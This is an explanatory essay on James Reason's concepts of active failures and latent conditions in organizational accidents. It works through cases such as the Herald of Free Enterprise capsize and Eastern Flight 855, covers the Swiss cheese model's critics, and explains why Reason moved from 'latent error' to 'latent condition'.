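# Active failures and latent conditions in organizational accidents

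## What active failures and latent conditions are

An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with a system, such as a pilot, a nurse or a ship's officer, and it does its damage at once. A latent condition is a weakness that an earlier decision about design, management, maintenance or regulation has left in a system. It lies dormant until it combines with other factors. James Reason (1938–2025), a psychologist at the University of Manchester, set out the distinction in 1990, using the terms "latent failures" and "latent errors", which he later replaced with "latent condition". He wanted to explain what he came to call organizational accidents, which happen in well-defended systems and have several contributing causes at different levels of an organization. One of his main examples was the loss of a British ferry.

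### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger and vehicle ferry, left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. It passed the outer harbour wall at 18:24, and as it gathered speed the sea came in over the lower vehicle deck. That deck had no walls across it. Water on such a deck runs to the lower side and pushes the ship further over, and the ferry capsized about four minutes after passing the harbour wall. The British government's summary of the case, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193; the official inquiry had confirmed 188 deaths when it reported in 1987.

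Mr Justice Sheen, the judge who held that inquiry, established what the crew had done. Closing the doors was the job of the assistant bosun, a junior member of the deck crew. After the bosun released him from cleaning work, he went to his cabin, fell asleep, and slept through the call to stations. The chief officer, who was supervising the loading of the lower deck, had a standing order to make sure the doors were secure. He saw a man he took to be the assistant bosun coming towards the door controls, and left for the bridge. The bosun, the last man on the deck, put the chain across behind the last car and left without closing the doors, because he had never thought of them as part of his duties. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, nobody reported a problem, and he sailed.

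Sheen then faulted the managers ashore for not thinking out how the officers should divide their duties on the Zeebrugge route. On the short Dover–Calais route, the company crewed its ships with a master and three deck officers. On the Zeebrugge route it used a master and two, reasoning that the four-and-a-half-hour crossing gave the officers more time to rest. But the company's written procedures called for an officer on the bridge about fifteen minutes before sailing, when that officer might still be loading vehicles. A senior master had pointed out the conflict to management in 1982. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) described the crew as "overworked and undermanned", a broader criticism than Sheen's.

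Managers had also pressed for speed. In a memo, the operations manager at Zeebrugge urged staff to put pressure on any first officer who was moving too slowly and to aim to sail fifteen minutes early. The company's standing orders did not mention closing the doors, and they allowed a master to assume that his ship was ready for sea unless a head of department told him otherwise. He could therefore assume it was ready even when nobody was on the vehicle deck to report a problem.

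In October 1983 a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, sailed from Dover with its doors open after its own assistant bosun fell asleep. In 1985 its captain asked the company to fit lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were open or shut. Managers passed the request round with jokes, and one asked whether the bridge also needed an indicator to show that the storekeeper was awake and sober. They did not fit the lights. After the capsize, the company installed them on its other ships within days. Sheen heard of at least five earlier occasions when the company's ferries had put to sea with doors open, and he concluded that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom. Prosecutors later charged the company with manslaughter.

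This case illustrates most of the subject's basic vocabulary. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, here the sea in front of an open vehicle deck. A *defence* is anything that stands between a hazard and harm. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, grouped defences into engineered ones, such as alarms and physical barriers, and those that rely on people or on procedures. The Herald had a steel door at the bow but relied on people and procedures alone to make sure it was shut. The lights would have added an engineered check.

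The crew were at the *sharp end*, where people operate a system directly. The *blunt end* consists of those who shape that work from a distance, in this case the company's directors and superintendents, the ship's designers and the officials who regulated the ship.

Reason defines an *error* as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal" (quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*). Sleeping through a call and mistaking one man for another are both errors. A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule, whether or not any harm is intended. A borderline example is the Herald, where officers had come to treat the order to secure the doors as satisfied once they believed that somebody was on hand to close them. A clearer example is Chernobyl, where, in Reason's account, the operators broke plant procedures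 and switched off one safety system after another.

A *local trigger* is a circumstance of the moment that combines with latent conditions to produce an accident. Reason gave the ferry's nose-down trim as an example. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper vehicle deck at high tide, so the crew took on ballast water to lower the bow, which brought the open doors closer to the sea. The tide was particular to that day, but the ramp had been the wrong height for the ship ever since the company put it on the route, so part of what Reason called a trigger was itself a latent condition. In 1990 he counted active failures among the local triggers, while in 2000 he listed the two separately. The wider 1990 usage is more convenient because an unsafe act and an unusual tide can play the same part in setting off an accident.

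### The definitions of 1990

In his 1990 paper, Reason defined active failures as "those errors and violations having an immediate adverse effect" and associated them with front-line operators: control room staff, ships' crews, train drivers, signalmen, pilots and air traffic controllers. He defined latent failures as "decisions or actions" whose damaging consequences "may lie dormant for a long time", until they combine with local triggers to breach the system's defences. He named designers, senior decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff as the people most likely to produce them. *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of the book he published in the same year, makes almost the same distinction between "active errors" and "latent errors", and adds construction workers to those who produce the latent kind.

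These definitions conflate three distinctions that do not always coincide: when the effect appears, where in the organization the act occurs, and whether the act was a mistake.

Timing is the only one of these that Reason wrote into both definitions. The "defining feature" of latent failures, he wrote, is that they were present well before anyone could have recognized the start of an accident. Active failures have "immediate" effects, but the word has to be read loosely. The Herald left its berth at 18:05 and capsized at about 18:28, so the assistant bosun's failure took more than twenty minutes to do harm. For the theory's purposes, an effect is immediate if it occurs in the same run of events as the act. The refusal to fit lights, by contrast, came well over a year before the capsize.

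Reason was more guarded about where in an organization each kind of failure originates. He wrote that active failures are "generally" the work of operators and that latent ones are "most likely" to come from people at a distance. These are tendencies, so a counterexample to either would not invalidate the definitions. Later writers have often treated them as strict rules. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery*, which applies Reason's model to operating theatres, sorts failures by position alone, classing those at the sharp end as active and those at the blunt end as latent.

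An active failure is by definition an error or a violation, so something went wrong in the act itself, whoever was to blame for it. A latent condition does not by itself show that anyone decided badly. In 1990 Reason mostly described latent failures in the language of fault, tracing them to "fallible decisions" and to the errors of people at the top, but by 2000 he wrote that the decisions behind latent conditions "may be mistaken, but they need not be". The ferry company made decisions of both sorts. Refusing to install the lights was a bad decision given what the managers already knew, because ships in the fleet had sailed with open doors before. There was a sensible reason for using two deck officers on a long crossing, but the arrangement still required the chief officer to be in two places at once.

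### The maintenance technician

A maintenance technician's mistake is a good test of the distinction, because the three differences conflict when applied to it. Suppose that a technician working overnight on an aircraft engine forgets to refit an oil seal, and the engine loses its oil on the next day's flight. The technician was working directly on the equipment. Reason called aviation maintenance "a hands-on activity", much like medical practice in many respects, and the paper on cardiac surgery lists engineers at the sharp end, with doctors, nurses and pilots. The omission was also clearly an error, but it had no effect until the engine ran.

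Reason counted maintenance workers among the sources of latent failures in both of his 1990 texts. This makes sense only if timing matters more than place. He described latent failures as the work of people "removed in both time and space" from the controls, which fits the technician if "the controls" means the cockpit but hardly fits if it means the engine. His definition covers the missing seal because it includes "decisions or actions", and nobody decided to leave the seal out.

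Forgotten maintenance steps are awkward to classify, but they aren't rare. Reason cited studies of nuclear power plants in which maintenance-related errors played a major part, and in which simple omissions (failures to carry out a necessary step) were the largest single category of human problem. A scheme that could not classify a forgotten maintenance step would miss much of what goes wrong in practice.

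Whether a failure is active or latent depends on the event under investigation, not on the technician's job, so anyone who applies the labels has to say first which event they mean. If the technician who forgot the seal drops a spanner across live terminals and is burned, that is an active failure, because the act and the harm belong to the same run of events. The forgotten seal could be given either label. Someone investigating the night's maintenance work would treat the omission as an active failure and look for the conditions behind it, perhaps a short-staffed shift or a task card that did not list the seal. Someone investigating the flight would treat the omission as a latent condition, because the seal was already missing when the crew arrived, and would look for any active failure in the crew's response.

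Harm can also soon follow a decision made at the blunt end, far from the controls. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, managers at the company that made its booster rockets overruled their own engineers, who had advised against launching in the cold. Reason gave no minimum period for dormancy, so it is unclear whether such a short delay counts.

### Where the idea came from

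More than a decade before Reason, the British sociologist Barry Turner argued that disasters develop unnoticed over a long period. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters to find what the disasters had in common. He divided the course of a disaster into stages, which a retrospective on his work, *Barry Turner* (2023), lists in order. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and matching precautions. During the *incubation period*, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices or understands them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap between the beliefs and reality. The disaster follows, then rescue, and later a revision of the beliefs that failed.

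According to Turner, people miss the signs during incubation because they hold rigid assumptions or a more visible problem distracts them. They also brush aside complaints from outsiders, let rules go out of date or unenforced, and are reluctant to fear the worst. He thought it rare for one person to cause a disaster by a single error in an area that people had believed secure. To do that, the person needs time and the resources of a large organization that helps unwittingly. He considered the nature of the last error relatively unimportant.

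The two theories overlap, but Turner was interested in what an organization fails to notice, and Reason in the decisions that create a weakness. The Herald could illustrate either theory. The captain of its sister ship had noticed the problem with the doors and asked the company for lights, but the company did not heed him. In a passage that *Barry Turner* reproduces, Reason later credited Turner with laying the groundwork for the study of organizational breakdown. He judged that Turner's emphasis on culture enriched the idea of latent conditions and did not necessarily conflict with it.

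Reason also drew on engineering. When he introduced the distinction in 1990, he referred readers to Jens Rasmussen and Ole Pedersen's 1984 conference paper on nuclear power plant safety, *Human Factors in Probabilistic Risk Analysis and in Risk Management*. Engineers who calculate a plant's risk have to assume a great deal about how people will run and maintain it. Rasmussen and Pedersen argued that once a plant has been accepted on the basis of such a calculation, its operators should treat those assumptions as conditions for safe operation and monitor them throughout the plant's life. An assumption that has stopped being true without anyone noticing is very close to what Reason meant by a latent failure.

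Two British inquiries gave the idea public weight. Sheen reported on the Herald in 1987, and Desmond Fennell reported in 1988 on the fire at King's Cross underground station in London. Reason wrote that the two had "dramatically reversed the usual practice" of concentrating on front-line operators, and that both had found the operators to be "the inheritors of system defects" that others had created. This is a fair account of what was new in the inquiries, but it understates how severely Sheen judged the crew. He described the chief officer's failure as the most immediate of all the faults that led to the disaster, and he suspended both the chief officer's and the captain's certificates.

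## How a decision made upstream contributes to an accident

Reason regarded errors as "consequences rather than causes", with origins "upstream" in the workplace and the organization. Saying that a ship's crew inherits other people's defects doesn't explain how a defect gets from a head office to a vehicle deck. In 1990 Reason described how these upstream origins connect to events downstream, starting with an organization in good working order.

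That description came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze's history of Reason's accident models, traces the first version to an evening in 1987, when Reason and Wreathall sketched it on a paper napkin in a pub. Reason had decided that he needed to describe how things should work before he could explain what went wrong. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes.

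### From the boardroom to the control room

Reason treated every complex technology as a form of production, whether it produces electricity, chemicals or ferry crossings, and gave it five elements:

- *Decision makers* are the system's designers and senior executives. They set its goals and share out money, equipment, people and time.
- *Line management* consists of the specialists who run departments such as operations, training and maintenance, and who put the executives' strategy into practice.
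- *Preconditions* are what the work needs before it can go well: reliable equipment of the right kind, and people who are skilled, alert, knowledgeable and motivated.
- *Productive activities* are what the people and machines actually do.
- *Defences* are the safeguards against foreseeable injury, damage or stoppages.

Executives can make fallible decisions, departments can develop deficiencies, and workers can be in states of mind, such as haste or ignorance of a hazard, that Reason called psychological precursors. Workers can then commit unsafe acts, and the defences may be too weak to contain them.

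Suppose the directors of a chemical company halve the training time for new control-room operators. They need not be reckless to do this. The saving is certain and will appear in the next accounts, while any harm to safety is uncertain and may never become apparent. Reason thought that this imbalance tends to make directors favour production over safety, even though the two goals are compatible in the long run.

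The training manager now has to drop half the course. She keeps the lessons on routine operation, which trainees need on their first day, and drops the simulator sessions on rare faults. New operators can run the plant on an ordinary night, but they don't know what a slow loss of coolant looks like. They also work slowly, so they are often behind. The plant can run this way for years without an accident.

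Then a cooling pump loses power. An operator who is behind with other tasks assumes the low reading comes from a faulty gauge and resets the alarm. A second operator is supposed to check such decisions, but he took the same short course and agrees. The last defence is an automatic shutdown, which doesn't depend on anyone's training. It works, and the company loses a batch of product.

The cut in training made each later step more likely, but not certain. Reason wrote that in a highly protected system, the chance that one isolated act gets through all the defences is "vanishingly small". Several factors must combine to open what he called a "trajectory of opportunity". He also acknowledged that people bring stress, ignorance and a tendency to err into every level of an organization, whatever the directors decide.

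### Types, tokens and "tokenism"

Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. For example, the letter e in "see" is one type with two tokens. Reason credited Patrick Hudson of Leiden University with first applying the distinction to accidents. In the chemical plant, deficient training is a type of failure, and the operators' haste and ignorance of slow coolant loss are two of its tokens. Haste is also a type, whose tokens are particular unsafe acts, such as skipping a reading, leaving a valve open, or resetting an alarm too soon.

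A deficiency in one department can produce several states of mind in workers, and the same state of mind can result from several deficiencies. Reason listed five precursors that poor training can produce: high workload, undue time pressure, a mistaken view of the hazards, ignorance of the system and poor motivation. Undue time pressure can also come from poor scheduling, inadequate procedures or maintenance failures. Each precursor can lead to what he called "an almost infinitely large set" of unsafe acts, depending on the task and the circumstances.

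This is why Reason thought it futile to prevent unsafe acts one at a time, a habit he called "tokenism". After the coolant incident, the company could forbid operators to reset that alarm without looking at the pump. The rule would prevent a repetition but not the next mistake a hurried, half-trained operator makes, which nobody can predict. Reason made an exception for recognizable categories of unsafe acts, such as failing to wear safety equipment, where a targeted campaign can work. For the rest, he recommended removing the precursors, and keeping defences in place because some unsafe acts will happen anyway.

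The argument is persuasive about tokens but less so about how much a company gains by correcting a type. If haste has four possible sources, better training removes only one. An investigator who finds that an operator was rushed also cannot tell from that alone which department to blame. Reason wrote only that correcting a type "could, in principle" eliminate a large class of tokens.

### Accidents without an error at the front line

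In the story so far, the directors' decision does harm through an operator's mistake, but it could also have weakened a defence directly. Suppose they had also cut the budget for testing the automatic shutdown, and its valve had seized. The next time the pump lost power, the plant could release its contents even if the operators did everything right.

Reason's 1990 paper mentions latent failures "in the defences themselves", but its diagram shows no separate route for them. Larouzee and Le Coze found one in a version he published in 1993, where an extra arrow runs from managers' decisions directly to the defences. They attribute the arrow to his study of accident reports, including those on the space shuttle Challenger. Reason later wrote that unsafe acts by front-line workers are "not essential – though common" in creating gaps in defences.

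*Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) gives the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia (2003) as the standard examples, because no unsafe act by either crew contributed. The design of Challenger's booster seals had always had a weakness, and *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) counts the decision to launch in cold weather as the event that activated it. Challenger is a clear example only if the front line means the astronauts, because the decision to launch would be a front-line error if the launch managers were counted there.

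### Three engines and one mistaken belief

An aircraft with three engines can survive the loss of one, as long as whatever stopped that engine does not stop the others. On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a Lockheed L-1011 with 172 people on board, was descending towards Nassau in the Bahamas when a warning light showed low oil pressure in the No. 2 engine. The crew shut the engine down and turned back to Miami. About eight minutes later, the gauges showed no oil in any of the three engines. The captain suspected the gauges, because he put the odds of losing all the oil at once at "one in millions". Then the No. 3 engine stopped, and the No. 1 stopped five minutes later. The aircraft glided for five minutes, down to 4,000 feet, before the crew restarted the No. 2 engine and reached Miami with nobody hurt.

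The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984). Each engine had a *master chip detector*, a magnetic plug in the oil line that catches metal particles, which are a sign of wear. Mechanics changed the plugs after about every 22 hours of flying. Each plug had two O-rings (ring-shaped seals) to keep oil from leaking out around it, and either one would have been enough. The night before the flight, two mechanics fitted all three plugs without O-rings.

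The mechanics normally collected the plugs, with the rings already on, from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three plugs from the stockroom. These came in sealed plastic with a tag marking them as serviceable, but without rings. He fitted two by feel, working by the headlights of a tug, and his colleague fitted the third. Neither looked for the rings. The work card told mechanics to install new ones, but they had long been signing for that step without doing it because they believed the day shift or a technician had already done it.

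The remaining defence was a leak check, in which the mechanics had to turn each engine over with its starter and look for leaking oil. They turned each engine for about ten seconds, since the card did not specify a time. In tests after the accident, the airline found that a leak took about twenty seconds to appear.

The aircraft had three engines, two rings for every plug, two mechanics and a leak test, but none of this redundancy helped. A single belief about who fitted the rings undermined most of it, and one vague instruction made the leak test ineffective on all three engines. Woods and colleagues call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause disables several components that should back each other up. The crew had looked for a common cause when they asked Miami whether the oil gauges shared an electrical supply. The question was sensible, but the gauges were not at fault. The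 captain's "one in millions" would have been reasonable if the three engines had lost their oil for unrelated reasons.

Eastern had also had plenty of warning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports 12 earlier incidents of oil loss in 20 months, eight of which ended with the crew shutting down an engine. The airline revised the work card after the first few incidents, then disciplined or retrained the mechanic after each later one. The FAA's inspector knew of all 12 and agreed that the individual mechanics were at fault. Eastern's engineers supported this conclusion by pointing out that other airlines used much the same procedure without the same trouble. But they were comparing written procedures, and Eastern's problem was that what its mechanics did differed from the written procedure.

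This is what Reason calls tokenism, and the results of Eastern's later changes support his case against it. After the accident, Eastern began issuing the rings in a separate packet attached to each plug, so that mechanics would not assume they were already on, and required the leak test to last at least thirty seconds. When the NTSB reported ten months later, no crew had shut down an engine because of a badly fitted plug. At the earlier rate, there would have been about four such shutdowns. This is limited evidence, because four is a small number and the mechanics were probably more careful after a near-disaster, whatever the packaging.

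### What a shared weakness does to the odds

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A plant has four defences, each of which normally fails 10% of the times it is needed. A shared weakness, such as poor training, is present 5% of the time and raises each defence's failure rate to 50%. The defences otherwise fail independently.

The average failure rate of each defence is

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12%.

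An engineer who knew only this average, and who assumed that the defences were independent, would multiply it by itself four times. The result is 0.12⁴, or about 0.02%, which is one occasion in 4,800. The true figure comes from working out the two situations separately:

0.95 × 0.10⁴ + 0.05 × 0.50⁴ = 0.0095% + 0.3125% ≈ 0.32%.

That is about one occasion in 310, nearly sixteen times the engineer's estimate. About 97% of the complete failures happen during the 5% of the time when the weakness is present.

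The same arithmetic shows which remedies are worth paying for.

| Change to the plant | All defences fail together |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32% |
| Halve the everyday failure rate, from 10% to 5% | 0.31% |
| Add a fifth defence with the same weakness | 0.16% |
| Remove the shared weakness | 0.01% |

Making each defence twice as good on ordinary days barely reduces the risk. Adding a fifth defence with the same weakness halves it, whereas adding an independent one that failed 12% of the time would cut it to about an eighth. Removing the weakness cuts the risk by a factor of about 32. These figures illustrate Reason's advice to act on failure types.

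The result depends on how much the shared weakness raises each defence's failure rate. If it raised the rate only to 20%, the true risk would be about 1.4 times the independent estimate, and the engineer's shortcut would do little harm. An investigator therefore has to show that the weakness made the defences much more likely to fail, not just that they shared it, because defences run by one organization nearly always have some weakness in common.

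### The nuclear industry figures

Reason cited data from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American industry body, as evidence that most trouble starts upstream. In 1985 INPO analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants from 1983 and 1984, and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% to human performance, 33% to design, 7% to manufacturing, 3% to external causes and 5% to other or unknown causes. Reason concluded that at least 92% of the root causes were man-made and that operators had initiated only about 8%.

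The 92% is the total for human performance, design and manufacturing. It is weak evidence about organizations, because people design and build every part of a nuclear plant, so almost any fault will be man-made.

The 8% carries the argument, and Reason did not explain how he reached it. INPO divided the human performance problems further:

| Human performance problem | Share of these problems | Share of all root causes |
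|---|---|---|
| Deficient procedures or documentation | 43% | 22.4% |
| Lack of knowledge or training | 18% | 9.4% |
| Failure to follow procedures | 16% | 8.3% |
| Deficient planning or scheduling | 10% | 5.2% |
| Miscommunication | 6% | 3.1% |
| Deficient supervision | 3% | 1.6% |
| Policy problems | 2% | 1.0% |
| Other | 2% | 1.0% |

"Failure to follow procedures" alone makes up 8.3% of all root causes, which matches Reason's figure. If his figure came from this category, he attributed a problem to an operator only when the operator had departed from a procedure. He would have attributed it to the organization when an operator misunderstood the plant or misheard a colleague.

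That choice assumes part of what the figures are supposed to prove. The category "lack of knowledge or training" covers both what the operator didn't know and what the training department didn't teach, so anyone who assigns it to one of them has already decided where the cause lies. Counting that category and miscommunication as operator errors raises the operators' share to about 21%. The share could also be lower than 8%, since maintenance workers fail to follow procedures too. Reason wrote that most of the root causes began in maintenance or in management decisions, but none of the categories he listed separates maintenance from operation.

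Counting causes instead of events can also understate how often operators were involved. The 180 events had 387 causes, or about two each. If operators initiated 8% of the causes, or about 32, they could have played a part in up to 18% of the events. If they initiated 21%, they could have played a part in up to 45%. Even on the count least favourable to Reason, most of the causes that INPO found were not operators' errors. The figures support the claim that investigators of nuclear events in those years found more wrong with procedures, design and training than with operators' conduct. They do not show how often the same defects exist in plants without such events, so they cannot show how dangerous the defects are.

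### Is it a row of dominoes?

The best-known form of Reason's account, which he published in 2000, is a picture of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defence, each hole is a weakness, and an arrow passes through when the holes line up. Three safety researchers have criticized the picture as too simple. Erik Hollnagel classed it as a "complex linear" model, one that looks beyond the individual but still links causes to effects in a line. Sidney Dekker objected that it treats an organization as a set of separate parts, which encourages managers to fix the parts and neglect the whole. Nancy Leveson called it another version of the domino model.

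The domino model dates from 1931, when H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents, compared an injury to the last of five dominoes. The first domino stood for a worker's ancestry and social environment, and its fall knocked down the others in turn, which stood for personal fault, an unsafe act, the accident and the injury.

Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, answered that Leveson had confused two kinds of cause. The fall of the first domino is *sufficient* for the fall of the last, if nothing interferes. Reason was looking for *but-for causes*, factors without which the accident would not have happened, though none of them need be enough to cause it alone. Defences differ from dominoes because when one fails, the next normally holds. The Eastern aircraft would very probably have reached Nassau if the cabinet had not been empty, or if the mechanics had run the engines for thirty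 seconds. But the empty cabinet would not have caused an accident if the mechanic had looked at what he was fitting.

Hopkins is right on this point. Reason's 1990 paper describes the factors in an accident as "each one necessary but singly insufficient", and his many-to-many links between departments and precursors do not form a single chain like a row of dominoes. Hopkins also rebuts Leveson's complaint that Reason overlooked causes laid down years earlier, since latent conditions are such causes. Dekker had argued that looking back at accidents is of doubtful value because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins answers that an investigator who wants to prevent the next accident doesn't have to predict it, only to find something that would have stopped the last one.

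The but-for test works better for failed defences, though, than for the decisions behind them. If the automatic shutdown at the chemical plant had failed, that failure would clearly have been a but-for cause of the release. It is much harder to say whether the cut in training was one, because a fully trained operator might also have misread the gauge. In the example of the four defences, each fails on 10% of occasions without the weakness and on 50% with it. On the simplest reading, one in five of the failures that happen while the weakness is present would have happened anyway. Upstream decisions mostly change probabilities. Reason's claim that accidents become more likely as latent conditions accumulate is statistical, like the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Hopkins recognizes statistical causes in a footnote but does not use them to defend Reason.

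Whether something counts as a but-for cause also depends on how one describes the accident. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson discusses the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, where a maintenance worker left out a disc meant to isolate a pipe during washing. By then cost-cutting had removed refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. Leveson argues that if the worker had put the disc in, something else would have set off an accident. If so, the omission was a but-for cause of the disaster that night, but not of Bhopal having a disaster at all. This is a good objection to investigations that stop at the trigger, but hardly one to Reason, who called preventing particular unsafe acts futile on much the same grounds.

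The causes of an accident can be hard to rank. In 1995, an aircraft crashed near Cali, Colombia, after the pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer instead of "ROZO" and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations of the mistake, including the crew's haste, inconsistent charts and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Hopkins accepts that any accident has endless but-for causes, and proposes concentrating on those that somebody can control. That is sensible advice, but all seven explanations at Cali would meet this test, so it doesn't help rank them.

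The charge of linearity is partly fair. In Leveson's account of Bhopal, safety declined through a series of small cost cuts, and nobody ever decided to run a dangerous plant. An explanation that begins with a "fallible decision" does not fit that history well. Leveson also argued that chains of events leave no room for feedback, and feedback mattered a great deal at Eastern. Each time managers there blamed a mechanic, they had one less reason to examine the procedure. Reason did describe this loop, writing that managers who blame a bad safety record on careless operators go on to make further fallible decisions. But the arrow in his Swiss cheese diagram runs only one way. Larouzee and Le Coze found a 1995 version with arrows in both directions, which Reason soon dropped.

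Leveson's complaint that the picture assumes independent defences is also still partly valid. Hopkins concedes that real defences are often not independent, but replies that this is "not the fault of the model". Reason's text does not require independence, and the idea that one bad decision can weaken several defences appears throughout it. But the picture shows a row of separate slices whose holes happen to line up, which looks like a run of bad luck. It does not show one decision making holes in several slices at once, and a reader who took the slices to be independent would underestimate the risk in the four-defence example by a factor of nearly sixteen.

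Readers misunderstand the picture. Larouzee and Le Coze cite a 2005 survey by Perneger in which only 30% of health professionals who said they were comfortable with it identified an active error as one of the holes, and half misread the arrow. Reason accepted a more basic limitation. He wrote in 2006 that no "crucial experiment" could lead anyone to reject the model, and that he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. Any accident in a defended system will involve some defences that failed and some earlier decisions that weakened them, so the fact that investigators can easily fit past disasters to the model is not evidence that it is true.

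## Why Reason replaced "latent error" with "latent condition"

Tracing an accident to an earlier decision does not by itself show that the decision was a mistake. Reason's first terms for such decisions implied that they were mistakes, and he used those terms for most of a decade.

### From error to failure to condition

According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason distinguished between active and latent errors in a paper for a 1988 World Bank workshop. In 1990 he used "latent failures" in his paper and "latent errors" in his book, apparently with the same meaning. He continued to use both terms. Larouzee and Le Coze note that a 1993 chapter uses "latent errors" although its title refers to "latent organisational failures", and *A systems approach to organizational error* (Reason, 1995) traced disasters to "latent failures and organizational errors arising in the upper echelons".

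Reason replaced "latent error" and "latent failure" with "latent condition" in his 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. In 1990 he had defined latent failures as "decisions or actions" with delayed consequences. SEBoK's *Latent (glossary)*, from a reference guide for systems engineers, adapts his 1997 wording, which describes unsafe conditions that may exist for years before they combine with local circumstances and active failures. The new term therefore refers to the state of the system that people's actions leave behind, rather than to the actions themselves. It is more exact because only the results of a decision can lie dormant.

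John Wreathall, the nuclear engineer who had helped Reason draw his first model, advised him to change the term. In a 2014 interview that Larouzee and Le Coze report, Wreathall explained that a decision can create a weakness in a system without being an error in itself. By the time the term changed, he and Reason were running a consulting firm whose clients included British Airways and British Petroleum. Larouzee and Le Coze do not suggest a commercial motive, though a term that implies no fault is also easier to use with managers who are paying for advice.

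Wreathall's argument fits what Reason wrote about errors in general. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of a later book, Reason observed that most people take an error to involve "some kind of deviation", for instance from what a person intended or from a suitable route to a goal. A decision that was sound when it was made and achieved its purpose does not deviate from anything, but it can still leave a hazard behind.

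### A reasonable budget that leaves a weakness

Suppose a hospital has £900,000 to spend on new equipment, and its operating theatres, intensive care unit and maternity unit each ask for £400,000. Incident records show that most equipment faults have occurred in the theatres and intensive care. The directors fund both departments' requests in full and give maternity the remaining £100,000. The maternity unit has to keep its old fetal monitors, which track a baby's heartbeat during labour.

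Two years later a neighbouring hospital closes its maternity unit, and births rise by a third. Midwives now have to move monitors from room to room. On a busy night a worn sensor produces a reassuring trace, and a midwife trusts it and misses the signs that a baby is in distress.

The shortage of good monitors was a latent condition, but it is hard to call the budget an error. Woods and colleagues argued that anyone who calls an action an error must state the standard it failed to meet, and they discussed three. The first is a formal model of how to do the task well, which would be little use to the directors because nobody knew the odds of each kind of equipment fault. The second is written policy, which the directors had followed. The third is what similar people would have done in the same situation, and other directors with the same records might well have divided the money the same way.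 Only the outcome counts against the decision, and Woods and colleagues warned that knowing the outcome biases judgements about the decision.

No other division of the money would have avoided the problem. An equal split would have left all three departments £100,000 short, creating three smaller weaknesses instead of one large one. This is why Reason could call latent conditions "inevitable" in 2000, and why he wrote that the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be".

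The directors could still have made a mistake later. When the neighbouring hospital announced its closure, they had cause to review the maternity budget. If they did not, the old monitors were now the result of a poor decision, even though the original choice had been reasonable. Reason made a similar point in 1990, when he wrote that organizations cannot avoid fallible decisions and should concentrate on detecting and repairing their bad effects.

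### Higher positions and more opportunity

In the 1990 paper, however, Reason compared latent failures to pathogens that a person carries before falling ill, and wrote that the higher someone's position in an organization, the greater that person's "opportunity for generating pathogens". This can be read without blaming senior managers, although it can sound like an accusation. The hospital's directors set budgets for every department, whereas a ward manager's decisions affect one ward. Even if both decide equally well, the directors will create more weaknesses because their decisions affect more departments.

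Read that way, the claim is compatible with Wreathall's argument. But in the same paper Reason also assumed that latent failures originate mainly in "the errors of high-level decision makers", which is incompatible with it. To change the term, he had to give up that assumption, but he could still hold that senior people have the most influence over how many latent conditions a system contains.

If sound decisions as well as errors produce latent conditions, a company cannot expect to get rid of them by appointing better directors. Even an excellent board has to keep looking for the weaknesses it has created.

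### Does the new term excuse managers?

The Herald of Free Enterprise is a good test because the company's managers had made both kinds of decision. Suppose an investigator listed two latent conditions behind the capsize: the bridge had no lights to show whether the doors were shut, and the ship sailed with only two deck officers under the master. Both statements would be true, but someone who read only the list could not tell that the staffing arrangement had a sensible reason, while managers had turned the request for door lights into a joke. The phrase "latent failure" would at least have prompted the reader to ask who had failed.

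The change was also one-sided. Until 1997 Reason attributed failures to both ends of an organization. Afterwards, he still described people at the sharp end as committing "active failures", but those at the blunt end as creating "conditions". A ship's officer could reasonably object that the new terms favored the directors over the crew.

There is no sign that Reason wanted to protect managers. In 2000 he criticized the practice of separating a worker's unsafe acts from the institution's responsibility, writing that it is "clearly in the interests of managers". The new term also didn't stop investigators from looking for culprits higher up. Larouzee and Le Coze quote a 2004 conference paper by Young and colleagues, who complained that investigations based on Reason's model could become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders". Reason had worried in 1997 that the search for remote causes had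 gone too far.

Unlike "latent error," "latent condition" leaves open whether anyone is to blame. An investigator can still ask what the managers knew, what else they could have done, and whether competent people in their place would have acted differently. But an investigator may name the condition and stop there, in which case the new term does soften the blame, whatever a court might later decide about the managers' legal responsibility.

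A gross managerial failure is evidence of what the managers will do next, and the word "condition" leaves out that evidence as well as any blame. In 1990 Reason described "pathological" organizations, which habitually sacrifice safety for productivity and actively get round safety regulations. If investigators reported only the conditions such a company had created, it could correct them all and the same managers would go on creating new ones.

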